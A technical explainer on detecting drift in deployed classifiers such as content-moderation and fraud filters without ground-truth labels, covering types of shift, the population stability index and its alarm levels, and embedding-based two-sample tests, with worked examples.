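# Detecting input drift in deployed classifiers without ground-truth labels

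## What drift is and why it must be detected without labels

Drift is a change over time in the data that reach a machine-learning model after its deployment. It is a particular concern for classifiers, which sort inputs into classes, such as harmful and harmless posts or fraudulent and honest payments. A classifier learns from labelled examples, for which somebody has already established the right answer, and its developers measure its errors on other labelled examples. The inputs then keep changing as slang shifts and fraudsters find new tricks, but the classifier still applies a rule that fitted older data. Fresh labels would show whether the rule still works, but they often arrive weeks late or never. Operators then rely on label-free indicators, which measure drift using only the inputs, the classifier's internal representation of them and its outputs.

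### From input to decision

A neural-network classifier typically turns an input into an embedding, a vector of several hundred or several thousand numbers, and then reduces the embedding to a single score that is higher the more likely the input is harmful. The classifier flags or blocks every input whose score reaches a threshold the operator sets. The social network Bluesky moderates images in roughly this way. The audit *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial service that scores images from 0 to 1 on about a hundred visual concepts, and fixed rules that turn some of those scores into labels. Under the rules Bluesky published in 2024, an image gets the self-harm label if its self-harm score is 0.96 or more.

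Four rates describe how such a system behaves. Prevalence is the share of all inputs that are truly harmful. Recall is the share of truly harmful inputs that the classifier flags, and the miss rate is one minus recall. The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. The flag rate, the share of all inputs that it flags, follows from the other three:

flag rate = prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate

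Anyone with access to the logs can compute the flag rate on the left-hand side, but measuring any of the quantities on the right requires labels. Many different combinations of those quantities give the same flag rate.

A classifier is a barrier when people rely on it to stop a hazard from causing harm. A miss lets the hazard through, so misses matter more than average accuracy. Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) therefore make recall the main safety objective of their toxicity filter in *DriftGuard*.

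### Where the labels go missing

Some labels arrive only after a delay. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) notes that a bank may learn that a payment was fraudulent only when the cardholder disputes it, which can take weeks. On Bluesky in 2025, the median post labelled as pornography got its label within seconds, evidently from an automated system. The median delay was 8.4 days for "rude" and 13 days for "intolerant", which are labels that people apply.

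The worse gap arises because the classifier's own decisions affect which cases get labels. A lender finds out whether applicants repay only if it accepted them. In moderation, labels are missing mainly for items the classifier let through, because reviewers mostly look at items that a classifier has flagged or a user has reported. A harmful post that is neither flagged nor reported leaves no record that it was harmful. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, point out that a wrong "safe" verdict is always a missed violation, which is then counted as ordinary passed traffic, so the number of blocks does not change. Fraud audits have the same problem. *Fraud Detection via Bayesian Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Gaussian Processes and Multilayer Networks* (2026) treats every case without confirmed fraud as unlabelled, not as verified harmless, because either nobody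 audited it or the audit may have missed fraud.

The Bluesky audit gives an idea of how many harmful posts reviewers can miss if they check only posts that have been labelled. Singh and colleagues first judged 1,000 posts that Bluesky had labelled, spread evenly over nine kinds of harm, and agreed with 83.7% of the labels. They then judged 1,000 posts drawn at random from the whole stream and found 27 harmful ones. Bluesky had labelled 6 of these, a recall of 22%. The recall estimate is rough because it rests on so few harmful posts (the 95% interval runs from about 11% to 41%), and the annotators judged replies without the conversation around them.

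Random samples can fill the gap, but labelling them is slow. Reviewers have to read 1,000 posts to find 27 harmful ones, and many harms are much rarer than that. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing site Pinterest replaced most of the human reading with a large language model, which cut the cost of labelling more than tenfold and the waiting time about fifteenfold. The site now measures prevalence every day, as a share of views instead of a share of items. But the model also mislabels some content, and these errors distort the results more when violations are rare. If 0.1% of views violate a policy and the model wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, about half of the violations it reports are false.

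Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, observes that a classifier whose accuracy has fallen from 95% to 80% gives no error signal until labels arrive, and that offline evaluation may reveal the drop only after days or weeks.

### Four kinds of shift

Let x be an input and y its correct label, harmful or harmless. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) assigns each moment its own probability distribution over the data. Drift occurs if two moments drawn at random have a positive probability of having different distributions or, equivalently, if the data and their arrival time are statistically dependent. Nobody can observe a distribution at an instant, so in practice a monitor compares a reference sample, which is stored data representing normal operation, with a window, which is a batch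 of recent inputs. Leong's monitor, for instance, freezes its reference sample before monitoring starts and then slides a window of the latest 100 or 200 scores along the stream. If the reference sample comes from a period when the classifier was already failing, the monitor will treat that failure as normal.

The joint distribution of inputs and labels, P(x, y), can be written as P(y) P(x|y) or as P(x) P(y|x). P(y) is the prevalence of harmful inputs, P(x|y) describes what harmful and harmless inputs look like, P(x) is the overall mix of inputs, and P(y|x) is the chance that a given input is harmful. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) classifies shifts by which of these four distributions change.

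**Covariate shift** is a change in P(x) that leaves P(y|x) unchanged. Suppose a platform opens in Brazil and the share of posts in Portuguese jumps. Whether a given post counts as a threat stays the same, but the training data contained few Portuguese threats, so the classifier may score them badly.

**Label shift** is a change in P(y) while P(x|y) stays the same. For example, the share of abusive posts might double after a football final, while the abusive posts themselves read like those of the week before. Recall and the false positive rate depend only on P(x|y), so they don't change. Accuracy and precision (the share of flagged items that are truly harmful) do change, and Prati and de Faria warn that an alarm tied to the overall error rate can therefore go off even though the classifier has not got worse. P(y|x) also changes for ambiguous inputs, because an ambiguous message is more likely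 to be abusive when abuse is more common.

**Concept shift** is a change in P(y|x) that occurs because the correct label for an input has changed. For example, when a platform rewrites its harassment policy, a post that was acceptable under the old rules may break the new ones. *Case as Judge* (2026) presents a moderation system designed for this kind of policy change, which revises the boundary of an existing label. The posts themselves may not change, in which case comparing inputs cannot reveal the shift.

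Unlike the other types, **adversarial shift** is defined by its cause: people change their inputs to get past the classifier. The standard example in moderation is users who write threats in coded language. P(x|y) changes for harmful inputs but not for harmless ones. Whether P(y|x) also changes depends on the code. A deliberately misspelled slur should always have been blocked, so its correct label is unchanged. But when a group adopts an innocent emoji as a slur, the emoji's meaning changes, so the attack also causes concept shift.

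| Shift | P(x) | P(y) | P(x∣y) | P(y∣x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate | changes | may change | changes | fixed |
| Label | changes | changes | fixed | changes for ambiguous inputs |
| Concept | may change | may change | changes | changes |
| Adversarial | changes | may change | changes for harmful inputs | may change |

The categories in the table can overlap. If harmful and harmless inputs never resemble each other, a change in the prevalence of harmful inputs alone meets the usual definitions of both label shift and covariate shift. González and colleagues keep the two separate by also requiring P(x|y) to change under covariate shift. Terms vary too. Hinder and colleagues report "real drift" as the usual name for a change in P(y|x) and "virtual drift" for a change in P(x), and other writers use "label shift" for the arrival of a new class.

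### Changes inside the system

All four shifts start with the people who send the inputs or the people who set the rules, but a monitor will also pick up changes that start in the operator's own software. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, mention a module that works in Celsius inside a system that assumes Fahrenheit, and they list such faults among the causes of covariate shift. That classification is slightly off, because such a fault can also change the right answer for the same recorded input. Suppose a data feed starts to send the age of an account in hours instead of days. A recorded value of 48 used to mean an account seven weeks old and now means one opened two days ago, so the right answer may well have changed, although no user has done anything new. The remedy also differs, because an engineer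 can repair the field without studying the users.

Replacing the embedding model causes a subtler kind of drift, because the classifier's final layer was trained on the old model's vectors and now receives different ones. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, simulated this by adding noise to the embeddings used by a toxicity classifier. Its ROC-AUC, a measure of how well the scores rank toxic comments above harmless ones, fell from 85% to 50%, or chance level, while its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. The experiment shows that confidence can stay high when a classifier fails, but it gives little evidence of how often real upgrades cause this, because the noise was artificial. The noise was also larger than the paper's figure of 2% suggests, since random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 in each of 896 coordinates moves the embedding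 by about 0.6 times its own length.

### The example filter

In a hypothetical example, a content filter screens 100,000 items a day, of which 1% are harmful. It scores each item in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)) for a probability p, so a score of 0 means even odds. Scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around a mean of 0 for harmless items and 3.61 for harmful ones. The threshold of 2.33 is 2.33 standard deviations above the harmless mean and 1.28 below the harmful mean, so 1% of harmless items and 90% of harmful items score above it.

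| | Blocked | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 990 | 98,010 | 99,000 |
| All items | 1,890 | 98,110 | 100,000 |

The flag rate is 1.89% and recall is 90%. Accuracy is 98.91%, but a filter that blocked nothing would score 99%, so average accuracy is a poor guide to how well a barrier works. The table also shows that a reviewer who checks passed items at random must read about 980 of them to find one that is harmful.

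The classifier's scores are not calibrated, meaning that its predicted probabilities do not match observed frequencies. An item exactly at the threshold has a predicted probability of 91%, but only about 6% of such items are harmful, because harmless items are much more common.

If prevalence doubles to 2% and nothing else changes (a pure label shift), the filter catches 1,800 harmful items, misses 200 and blocks 980 harmless ones. The flag rate rises by nearly half to 2.78%, and any useful monitor will detect the change. Recall is still 90%, so the filter works as well as before, although twice as many harmful items get past it. The scores alone cannot establish that prevalence has doubled. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) notes that, under its assumptions, label shift and covariate shift are impossible to distinguish from data alone. Here the same scores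 would also fit a covariate shift in which items at each score kept their old chance of being harmful, and prevalence would then be about 1.7%.

### Change and damage

*Expert-Driven Monitoring of Operational ML Models* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difficulty with a web shop whose model uses customers' age and recent page visits to predict who will leave. In one scenario, the shop advertises to young people, and the customers' ages shift but the model's rule remains valid. In another, a competitor's advertising draws the shop's young customers away, so page visits shift and the rule no longer holds. A monitor that tracks the inputs raises an alarm in both cases and cannot distinguish the harmful shift from the harmless one.

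More data of the same kind would not settle this. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proves that if nothing restricts how the outstanding labels may behave, any record of inputs, scores, audits and labels received so far is equally consistent with every current automated decision being right and with every one being wrong. This is a worst case, and real labels rarely vary so much, but any conclusion about present errors still rests on an assumption about how the past carries over, which the unlabelled data cannot supply. Leong likewise describes the monitor's high detection rate as detection of a constructed change in scores, not of lost accuracy. Evaluating any label-free indicator therefore requires asking whether it measures change in the inputs or damage to the decisions.

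## The population stability index and its alarm levels

The population stability index (PSI) reduces the difference between two samples of one variable to a single number. It comes from credit scoring, where banks use it to check whether current loan applicants still resemble those whose data they used to build a scoring model. Monitoring software now computes it for any model's inputs and scores. PSI measures how much the data have changed but does not show whether the model is making more errors.

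To compute it, an analyst divides the variable's range into B bins and finds what share of each sample falls in each bin. If q is a bin's share of the reference sample and p its share of the window, then

PSI = Σ (p − q) ln(p/q)

where the sum runs over the bins. The difference and the logarithm always have the same sign, so no term is negative, and a rise in one bin cannot cancel a fall in another.

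The formula is a symmetrised version of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σ p ln(p/q), a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. That divergence depends on which distribution comes first. Adding the two directions removes the dependence:

KL(p‖q) + KL(q‖p) = Σ p ln(p/q) + Σ q ln(q/p) = Σ (p − q) ln(p/q)

Statisticians know this sum as the Jeffreys divergence, after Harold Jeffreys, who introduced it in the 1940s.

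### A ten-bin example

Suppose the operator of the example filter monitors message length. The reference sample and the window each have 1,000 messages, with a median length of 100 characters in the reference sample and 135 in the window. In both, the logarithm of length follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Quantile bins divide the reference sample into equal tenths. The table shows expected counts to keep chance variation out of the example.

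| Length in characters | Reference | Window | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 28 | 100 | 57 | 0.0242 |
| 28–42 | 100 | 70 | 0.0107 |
| 43–58 | 100 | 78 | 0.0055 |
| 59–77 | 100 | 85 | 0.0024 |
| 78–99 | 100 | 92 | 0.0007 |
| 100–128 | 100 | 99 | 0.0000 |
| 129–168 | 100 | 108 | 0.0006 |
| 169–231 | 100 | 117 | 0.0027 |
| 232–359 | 100 | 131 | 0.0084 |
| 360 or more | 100 | 163 | 0.0308 |
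| All | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.086 |

The first row contributes (0.057 − 0.100) × ln(0.057/0.100) = 0.0242. The two outermost bins account for nearly two thirds of the total.

PSI for the same messages changes with the choice of bins. With ten equal-width bins of 250 characters, 82% of the reference sample falls in the first bin, the last few bins hold about one message each, and PSI drops to about 0.05. Merging neighbouring quantile bins gives 0.080 with five bins and 0.057 with two. Merging can lower PSI but never raise it, because it hides any movement between the merged bins. *On testing the hypothesis of population stability for credit risk scorecards* (du Pisanie and Visagie, 2020) gives an extreme example in which ten bins of 10% each change to alternating shares of 5% and 15%. PSI is 0.275 with the ten bins, but 0 after neighbours are merged into five. *Measures of Population Stability*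 (2023) objects to PSI partly for this reason. PSI also ignores the order of the bins, so a message that moves to the next bin counts as much as one that moves from the shortest bin to the longest.

Empty bins cause more trouble, because the logarithm becomes infinite when either share is zero. *Measuring data drift with the unstable population indicator* reports a simulation that compared 1,000 values from a normal distribution with 50, 100 or 1,000 values from a second one, whose mean was up to 2.5 standard deviations away. With bins set by a common software routine, only 4 of the 1,800 comparisons gave a finite PSI.

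Analysts handle empty bins in several ways. Some merge bins until none is empty. Others leave out the empty bin's term, which discards the clearest evidence of change, that a whole type of input has vanished. Others replace the zero with a small number, but the result depends on the number chosen. If the shortest tenth of messages disappeared from the window, that bin would add 0.46 to PSI with a substitute share of one in a thousand and 1.15 with one in a million. The unstable population indicator is a more principled version of this fix. It adds the equivalent of one extra item, spread over all the bins, inside the logarithm.

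Another option is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each sample with the average of the two. It stays finite when a bin is empty and cannot exceed ln 2, or about 0.69. Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, recommends it when some categories are small. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) also points out that a single bin can dominate PSI and set off false alarms, but warns that the Jensen–Shannon divergence is less sensitive to drift. A bin that grows from 0.5% to 5% of the data adds 0.104 to PSI on its own. That may be a nuisance for a lender, but the operator of a content filter would probably want to know about a tenfold rise in a rare kind of message.

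### Where 0.10 and 0.25 come from

By the usual rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.10 indicates little change, one between 0.10 and 0.25 should be investigated, and one above 0.25 requires action. In *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (2023), Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues trace these levels and the index's name to E. M. Lewis's 1994 book *Introduction to Credit Scoring*. Lewis gave the levels in an example, without stating a statistical hypothesis or tying them to a sample size. Credit scoring textbooks repeated them, and people in other fields copied them from the textbooks.

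In *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, Yurdakul (2018) observed that practitioners used these levels without reference to how often they raise a false alarm or miss a real change. The upper level also varies between sources. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, and *Details about the Population Stability Index (PSI)*, a help page from the statistics company Minitab, both set it at 0.2.

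### PSI when nothing has changed

Two samples from the same unchanging stream almost never have identical shares in every bin, so PSI is above zero even without drift. How far above follows from a short calculation. For small differences ln(p/q) is close to (p − q)/q, so PSI is close to Σ (p − q)²/q, the sum behind Pearson's chi-square test. Let n be the size of the reference sample, m the size of the window and π the true share of a bin. The difference between the two observed shares then has a variance of π(1 − π)(1/n + 1/m). Dividing by π and adding up over the bins gives the average PSI without drift:

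(B − 1) × (1/n + 1/m)

The full distribution is approximately (1/n + 1/m) times a chi-square variable with B − 1 degrees of freedom, which is the sum of the squares of B − 1 independent standard normal variables. The true shares drop out, so the same critical values serve every variable. The approximation requires an expected count of at least about five in every bin of both samples. For ten bins and two samples of equal size, it gives these values:

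| Items in each sample | Average PSI without drift | Level that 5% of comparisons exceed | Share of comparisons above 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 83% |
| 200 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 35% |
| 500 | 0.036 | 0.068 | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.018 | 0.034 | almost none |
| 100,000 | 0.00018 | 0.00034 | almost none |

A monitor that compares 200 recent items with 200 stored ones will therefore report at least "moderate" change about a third of the time when nothing has happened. At 100,000 items a side, the 0.10 level is about 300 times the level that noise exceeds in one comparison in twenty, so it ignores many changes that the data establish beyond doubt. The message-length example shows both problems. From samples of 1,000, its PSI of 0.086 is strong evidence of change, yet it stays under 0.10. From samples of 200, the same value would be slightly below the average for no change at all. (Minitab's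 page states that PSI tends to increase with sample size. Without drift it does the opposite.)

Simulations agree with the formula. Potgieter and colleagues treated the reference shares as known exactly and drew a million data sets for each setting. Without any drift, the index reached 0.25, the level at which a new model may be needed under Lewis's rule, in 23.6% of samples of 50 items in ten bins. The share fell to 2.3% for 50 items in five bins and 0.9% for 100 items in ten bins. For larger samples, du Pisanie and Visagie ran a million simulations at each of four sizes from 1,000 to 1,000,000, also with ten bins, and the index never reached 0.10.

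### Alarm levels that take account of sample size

The simplest replacement for the fixed levels is a critical value from the chi-square distribution. For a 5% false-alarm rate with ten bins, the monitor raises an alarm when PSI exceeds 16.9 × (1/n + 1/m), where n and m are the sizes of the two samples. With five bins, 16.9 is replaced by 9.5, and with twenty bins by 30.1. Ba tested the rule on 10,000 simulated pairs of samples with five bins and found a false-alarm rate of 5.8% with 100 items in each sample and 5.0% with 1,000.

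Leaving out the 1/n term amounts to treating the reference sample as exact. In the same simulations, this raised the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 32% when the two samples were equally large. Because of the 1/n term, a large window cannot make up for a small reference sample. With ten bins and 100 reference items, the alarm level never falls below 0.169, however many recent items the operator collects.

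When bins are too sparse for the chi-square approximation, an operator can find the critical value by simulation. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Allison and colleagues, 2023) describes how to do this by drawing many samples of the window's size from the reference shares, computing PSI for each, and taking the value that only 5% of them exceed. This again treats the reference shares as exact, so an operator with a small reference sample should simulate both the reference sample and the window.

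Critical values solve the problem of small samples, but in large samples almost any change is statistically significant. Du Pisanie and Visagie simulated samples of 100,000 in which one bin had fallen from 10% to 9.5% and its neighbour had risen to 10.5%. The test rejected "no change" more than 99.9% of the time, although few lenders would care about such a shift. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men among 100,000 customers goes from 50% to 50.5%, and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, gives a p-value of 0.15%. A platform that screens 100,000 items a day would get such alarms constantly, because its traffic varies slightly from day to day.

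### Stating how much change is acceptable

Several proposals test whether the population has changed by more than a tolerable amount, rather than whether it has changed at all. The most developed is the Population Resemblance Statistic (PRS) of Potgieter and colleagues, which uses the Pearson sum, Σ (p − q)²/q, but sets its alarm levels in a new way. The operator chooses a tolerance δ, the largest acceptable change in any bin's share, and a multiplier M such that a change of Mδ is clearly too large. The alarm levels then come from the non-central chi-square distribution, which describes the Pearson sum when the true shares have moved. With the paper's settings for bank data, the statistic exceeds the upper level only 5% of the time when the population has shifted by δ, and stays below the lower level only 10% of the time when the shift is Mδ.

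The paper checked these rates by simulating 30 sizes of shift, with 100,000 samples for each, in settings ranging from 50 borrowers in five risk categories to 10,000 in twenty. The observed rates were close to the intended ones. It then compared methods on portfolios from a South African financial company. In one portfolio, five categories were expected to hold 10 borrowers each but held 2, 9, 12, 13 and 14. The PSI was 0.31, high enough under the fixed levels to call for a new model. The PRS gave an intermediate result, which called for closer monitoring, and the chi-square critical values raised no alarm. In portfolios of 2,000 or more borrowers, the fixed levels almost never raised an alarm, while the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test nearly always did.

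With its default settings, the PRS still does not fully distinguish changes that matter from changes that are merely easy to detect. Although δ is called a tolerance, its recommended value is a multiple of the sampling error, so it shrinks as the sample grows, from 4.0 percentage points for 50 borrowers in five categories to 0.15 points for 10,000 in twenty. In one of the larger portfolios, the PRS indicated that a new model was needed although no category's share had moved by more than 0.72 percentage points.

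The test that du Pisanie and Visagie propose avoids this. Its statistic is the largest relative change in any bin, and its tolerance is a business decision that does not depend on the sample size. In their example with ten risk categories, the lender cares about the best six and accepts relative changes of up to 20%. The alarm level is 43% for a sample of 1,000, 22.3% for 100,000 and 20.7% for a million, approaching the 20% tolerance as the allowance for noise shrinks. However, du Pisanie and colleagues note that a variable with many small bins triggers the alarm easily, because a small absolute change in a small bin is a large relative change.

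Their review also suggests reporting the overlap, Σ min(p, q), which is the share that the two distributions have in common. The overlap is 99.5% for the male customers and 88% in the message-length example, so 12% of that window's messages would have to change bins to restore the old pattern. Most people will find that easier to judge than a PSI of 0.086.

*Measuring data drift with the unstable population indicator* goes further and advises against any common cut-off, arguing that each use needs its own level because a model depends more on some inputs than on others and some errors are more serious than others. Minitab's page similarly suggests adjusting the levels to how well they correspond to the model's performance, which requires labels for some period. An operator without such labels can still compute PSI between pairs of ordinary past weeks to see how high it normally goes. This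 captures daily and weekly patterns, which the chi-square formula misses because it assumes that items arrive independently from a fixed distribution.

### The case for fixed levels

Fixed levels deserve more credit than their critics give them. As samples grow, PSI settles at the true divergence between the two populations, so for a given set of bins, a value of 0.10 represents the same amount of change in ten thousand items as in ten million. A p-value, by contrast, falls towards zero as the sample grows if there is any real change, however slight. Ba criticises the fixed levels for lacking a statistical basis, but also recommends always reporting an estimate of the size of the change alongside a significant result.

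One common criticism seems to me misdirected.

The 0.25 level produces too many false alarms on small samples. In a simulation by Potgieter and colleagues, 55% of samples of 50 items reached it under a moderate shift, with a true PSI of 0.10. Under the same shift, only 0.03% of samples of 500 items in ten bins reached it. Potgieter and colleagues consider that low rate a flaw in the level, but a population whose true PSI is 0.10 should not reach 0.25.

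The defence still depends on the levels representing a size of change that matters, and it is weaker on this point. In an appendix to an earlier version of their paper, Potgieter and colleagues calculated how much change per bin the levels imply when all bins start out equal. With ten bins, a PSI of 0.10 corresponds to a typical change of 2.5 to 3.6 percentage points per bin, and 0.25 corresponds to 3.9 to 6.2 points. With five bins, 0.10 corresponds to 5.5 to 7 points. They concluded that Lewis probably did not choose the levels to represent particular amounts of change.

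PSI also does not measure how much damage a change does. In the example filter, doubling the prevalence of harmful items lets twice as many through, but the PSI for the scores is only about 0.0009 over ten quantile bins. The 0.10 alarm level would miss this change, although the PSI would almost certainly exceed the chi-square critical value for two samples of 100,000. A sensible alarm rule therefore requires both that PSI exceed the critical value for the sample size and that the change be large enough to matter for that variable. For the scores of a filter for rare harms, "large enough" may be far below 0.10.

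### What one feature at a time leaves out

Operators usually compute PSI separately for each input feature, which shows which features have changed. *CredWise* (2026), a study of credit-risk assessment, compared loans from 2007–2016 with later ones on twelve selected features. PSI rose from 0.097 in 2017 to 0.33 in 2018 for borrowers' use of their revolving credit, and from 0.074 to 0.15 for the interest rate. The other ten features stayed below 0.10 in both years.

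The list leaves out any change in how features combine. Suppose half the messages on a platform come from new accounts, half contain a link, and the two properties are unrelated, so each of the four combinations makes up 25% of traffic. Then spammers arrive and some users with old accounts stop posting links. Now 45% of messages come from new accounts and contain a link, 45% come from old accounts and contain none, and the other two combinations make up 5% each. Half the messages still come from new accounts and half still contain a link, so PSI is zero for each feature, but it is 0.88 when computed over the four combinations.

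Tracking correlations as well is a partial remedy. *Runtime Uncertainty Monitoring for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Using Bayesian Networks* (2026) computes PSI for each variable and separately measures how much the correlation matrix has changed. That would catch the spammers, but correlations describe only linear relationships between pairs of variables.

Binning all the features jointly would catch every kind of combination in principle, but the number of bins grows too fast. Six features with ten bins each produce a million combinations, so most would be empty even with a day's traffic of 100,000 items. *Measuring data drift with the unstable population indicator* suggests adding the squares of the separate values instead. This yields one number for the whole data set, but it is still zero if every separate value is zero. The problem is worst for text and image classifiers, because an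 embedding has too many coordinates to bin jointly and a single coordinate rarely means anything on its own.

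## Two-sample tests on embeddings

Binning suits a single variable such as message length, but no single variable captures the content of a text or image. Two threatening messages may share no words, and shifting a photograph one pixel to the left changes most of its pixel values but not what it shows. Monitors for text and images therefore apply a two-sample test, a statistical test of whether two samples come from the same distribution, to the embeddings of the reference sample and the window.

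### What an embedding leaves out

The classifier's own embedding, taken from the layer just before the final decision, requires the least extra computation because the classifier already produces it. *Unsupervised Concept Drift Detection from Deep Learning Representations in Real-time* (Greco, Vacchetti and colleagues, 2024) adds that embeddings are less noisy than raw inputs and have a simpler structure. The alternative is a general-purpose encoder, a separate model that places texts of similar meaning close together.

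*Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) notes that two-sample tests can give different answers for the same data in different representations. A filter trained to recognise threats learns to keep the features that distinguish them and may discard the rest, so its embeddings may barely move when users take up a new topic. A general-purpose encoder's embeddings will reflect the new topic, even if the filter classifies messages about it correctly. Neither model is likely to reveal the change when a group adopts an innocent emoji as a slur, because both learned the emoji in its old sense and will place the new messages among harmless ones.

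Any embedding maps many different inputs to nearly the same vector, so the inputs can change without changing the distribution of embeddings. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) concede that such cases are trivial to construct, but suspect that these almost never arise unless someone is trying to cause them. They do not offer their methods as a defence against worst-case attacks.

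Both samples must also be embedded with the same version of the embedding model. A new version changes every vector, so the test detects a shift even if the inputs have not changed. The new version may also break the classifier.

### A separate test for each coordinate

The simplest procedure applies the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test to one coordinate at a time:

1. Embed every item in both samples, which gives K numbers per item.
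2. For each coordinate, find the KS statistic, D = max |F(z) − G(z)|, where F(z) and G(z) are the shares of reference and window values at or below z.
3. Convert each D into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if nothing has changed.
4. Raise an alarm if the smallest p-value is below α/K, where α is the false-alarm rate that the operator accepts.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by K, the number of coordinates tested. Many text models produce 768 coordinates, and if each were tested at the 5% level, about 38 would show a significant change by chance. The correction lowers the level for each coordinate to 0.0065%, which keeps the overall false-alarm rate at or below 5% however the coordinates depend on one another. It also makes each test less sensitive. With 1,000 items in each sample, the gap between the samples' cumulative distributions must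 reach 10.2 percentage points, compared with 6.1 for a single uncorrected test. For a normally distributed coordinate, the mean has to move by about 0.25 standard deviations instead of 0.15.

Testing each coordinate separately misses changes in how coordinates combine, as does computing a separate PSI for each feature. Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, tried the coordinate-by-coordinate test on 20 artificial data streams in which each feature kept its distribution but the relationship between features and class label changed. They gave the tests the labels as well as the features. In two of the five families of streams, that test detected none of the changes, while tests that used the whole vector detected all of them.

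### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole vectors. It relies on a kernel, a function that turns the distance between two embeddings into a similarity, usually

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

The similarity is 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a speed set by the bandwidth σ. If two samples come from the same distribution, an item should on average be as similar to items in the other sample as to items in its own. Hence

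MMD² = (average similarity within the reference sample) + (average similarity within the window) − 2 × (average similarity between the two)

If these averages are 0.61, 0.60 and 0.59, MMD² is 0.03. With this kernel, the true value is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so MMD can in principle detect any difference, including one in how coordinates combine. But nothing in the number 0.03 shows whether it is large. The full procedure therefore compares it with values that arise by chance:

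1. Set σ to the median distance between all pairs of items in the two samples together. With a much smaller σ every item looks unlike every other, and with a much larger one they all look alike.
2. Compute MMD², leaving out each item's similarity to itself.
3. Pool the two samples, shuffle them, deal them into two groups of the original sizes and recompute MMD². Repeat this many times.
4. Take as the p-value the share of all these values, the original included, that are at least as large as the original. Raise an alarm if it is below α.

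Leong used 1,000 shuffles to set the alarm level for a safety classifier's embeddings. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) used 100, so its p-values can't fall below about 1%.

For some tests, a formula can give the p-value without shuffling, but this is risky on real text. In *ASK-NN*, Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev (2026) propose a test that counts how many reference items have another reference item as their nearest neighbour in the pooled data. With two samples of 1,000, the count is about 500 without drift, and drift usually raises it. They compared embeddings of research abstracts written by people with those of abstracts written by GPT-4. The test could distinguish the two, but its false-alarm rate could stray from the intended 5% when p-values came from a formula. Shuffling brought the rate back close to 5%.

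Shuffling assumes that items are interchangeable when nothing has changed. Duplicates violate this assumption, since 200 copies of one spam message are not 200 independent pieces of evidence. Daily cycles also violate it, since a window from the middle of the night will differ from a reference sample that covers whole days.

MMD also takes a lot of computation and memory, because it compares every item with every other. Running it on a full day of the example filter's traffic and an equally large reference sample would require a table of 40 billion similarities, or about 160 gigabytes at four bytes each.

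### Training a classifier to tell old data from new

A domain classifier turns drift detection into a prediction problem. If a model can tell recent items from old ones, the two must differ.

1. Mark every reference item "old" and every window item "new", using equal numbers of each.
2. Split both groups in half at random.
3. Train a classifier on the first halves to predict which mark an item has.
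4. Measure its accuracy on the second halves and compare it with the 50% expected from guessing.

Splitting the items into training and test halves is essential because a linear classifier with 768 inputs can perfectly separate almost any 769 items, however an analyst assigns them to the two samples. Accuracy on the training items is therefore not evidence of drift. Test accuracy can also be unreliable if near-duplicates of the same message land in both halves.

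Suppose the domain classifier labels 1,060 of 2,000 held-out items correctly, or 53%. Guessing would get 1,000 right on average, with a standard deviation of √(2,000 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 22.4. The result is therefore z = 60/22.4 = 2.7 standard deviations above chance. If nothing had changed, a result at least this high would occur fewer than four times in a thousand, so the operator can reject the hypothesis of no change.

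The accuracy also sets an upper limit on the overlap between the two distributions. The best possible accuracy is 1 minus half the overlap, so if the true accuracy is 53%, the overlap is at most 94%.

The domain classifier's accuracy, however, gives no information about the filter's errors. For example, accuracy is exactly 53% if 6% of the window is an entirely new kind of item that the domain classifier always recognises, and it calls everything else "old". In the example filter, that would be 6,000 items a day. At the same 53% accuracy, the filter's recall stays at 90% if those items are harmless posts about a football tournament that score far below the threshold, but drops to 12% if they are threats in a new code that the filter passes.

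Accuracy is an insensitive measure when the new items are rare. If only 1% of the window is new, the same perfect domain classifier reaches 50.5% accuracy, and on 2,000 held-out items z is 0.45. Yet all ten items it marks as new come from the window, which would have a probability of about one in a thousand if nothing had changed. An operator worried about rare harms should therefore look at which items get the highest "new" scores as well as at overall accuracy. Training the classifier is harder, because it has to learn the new kind of item from about ten examples.

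### The comparison by Rabanser and colleagues

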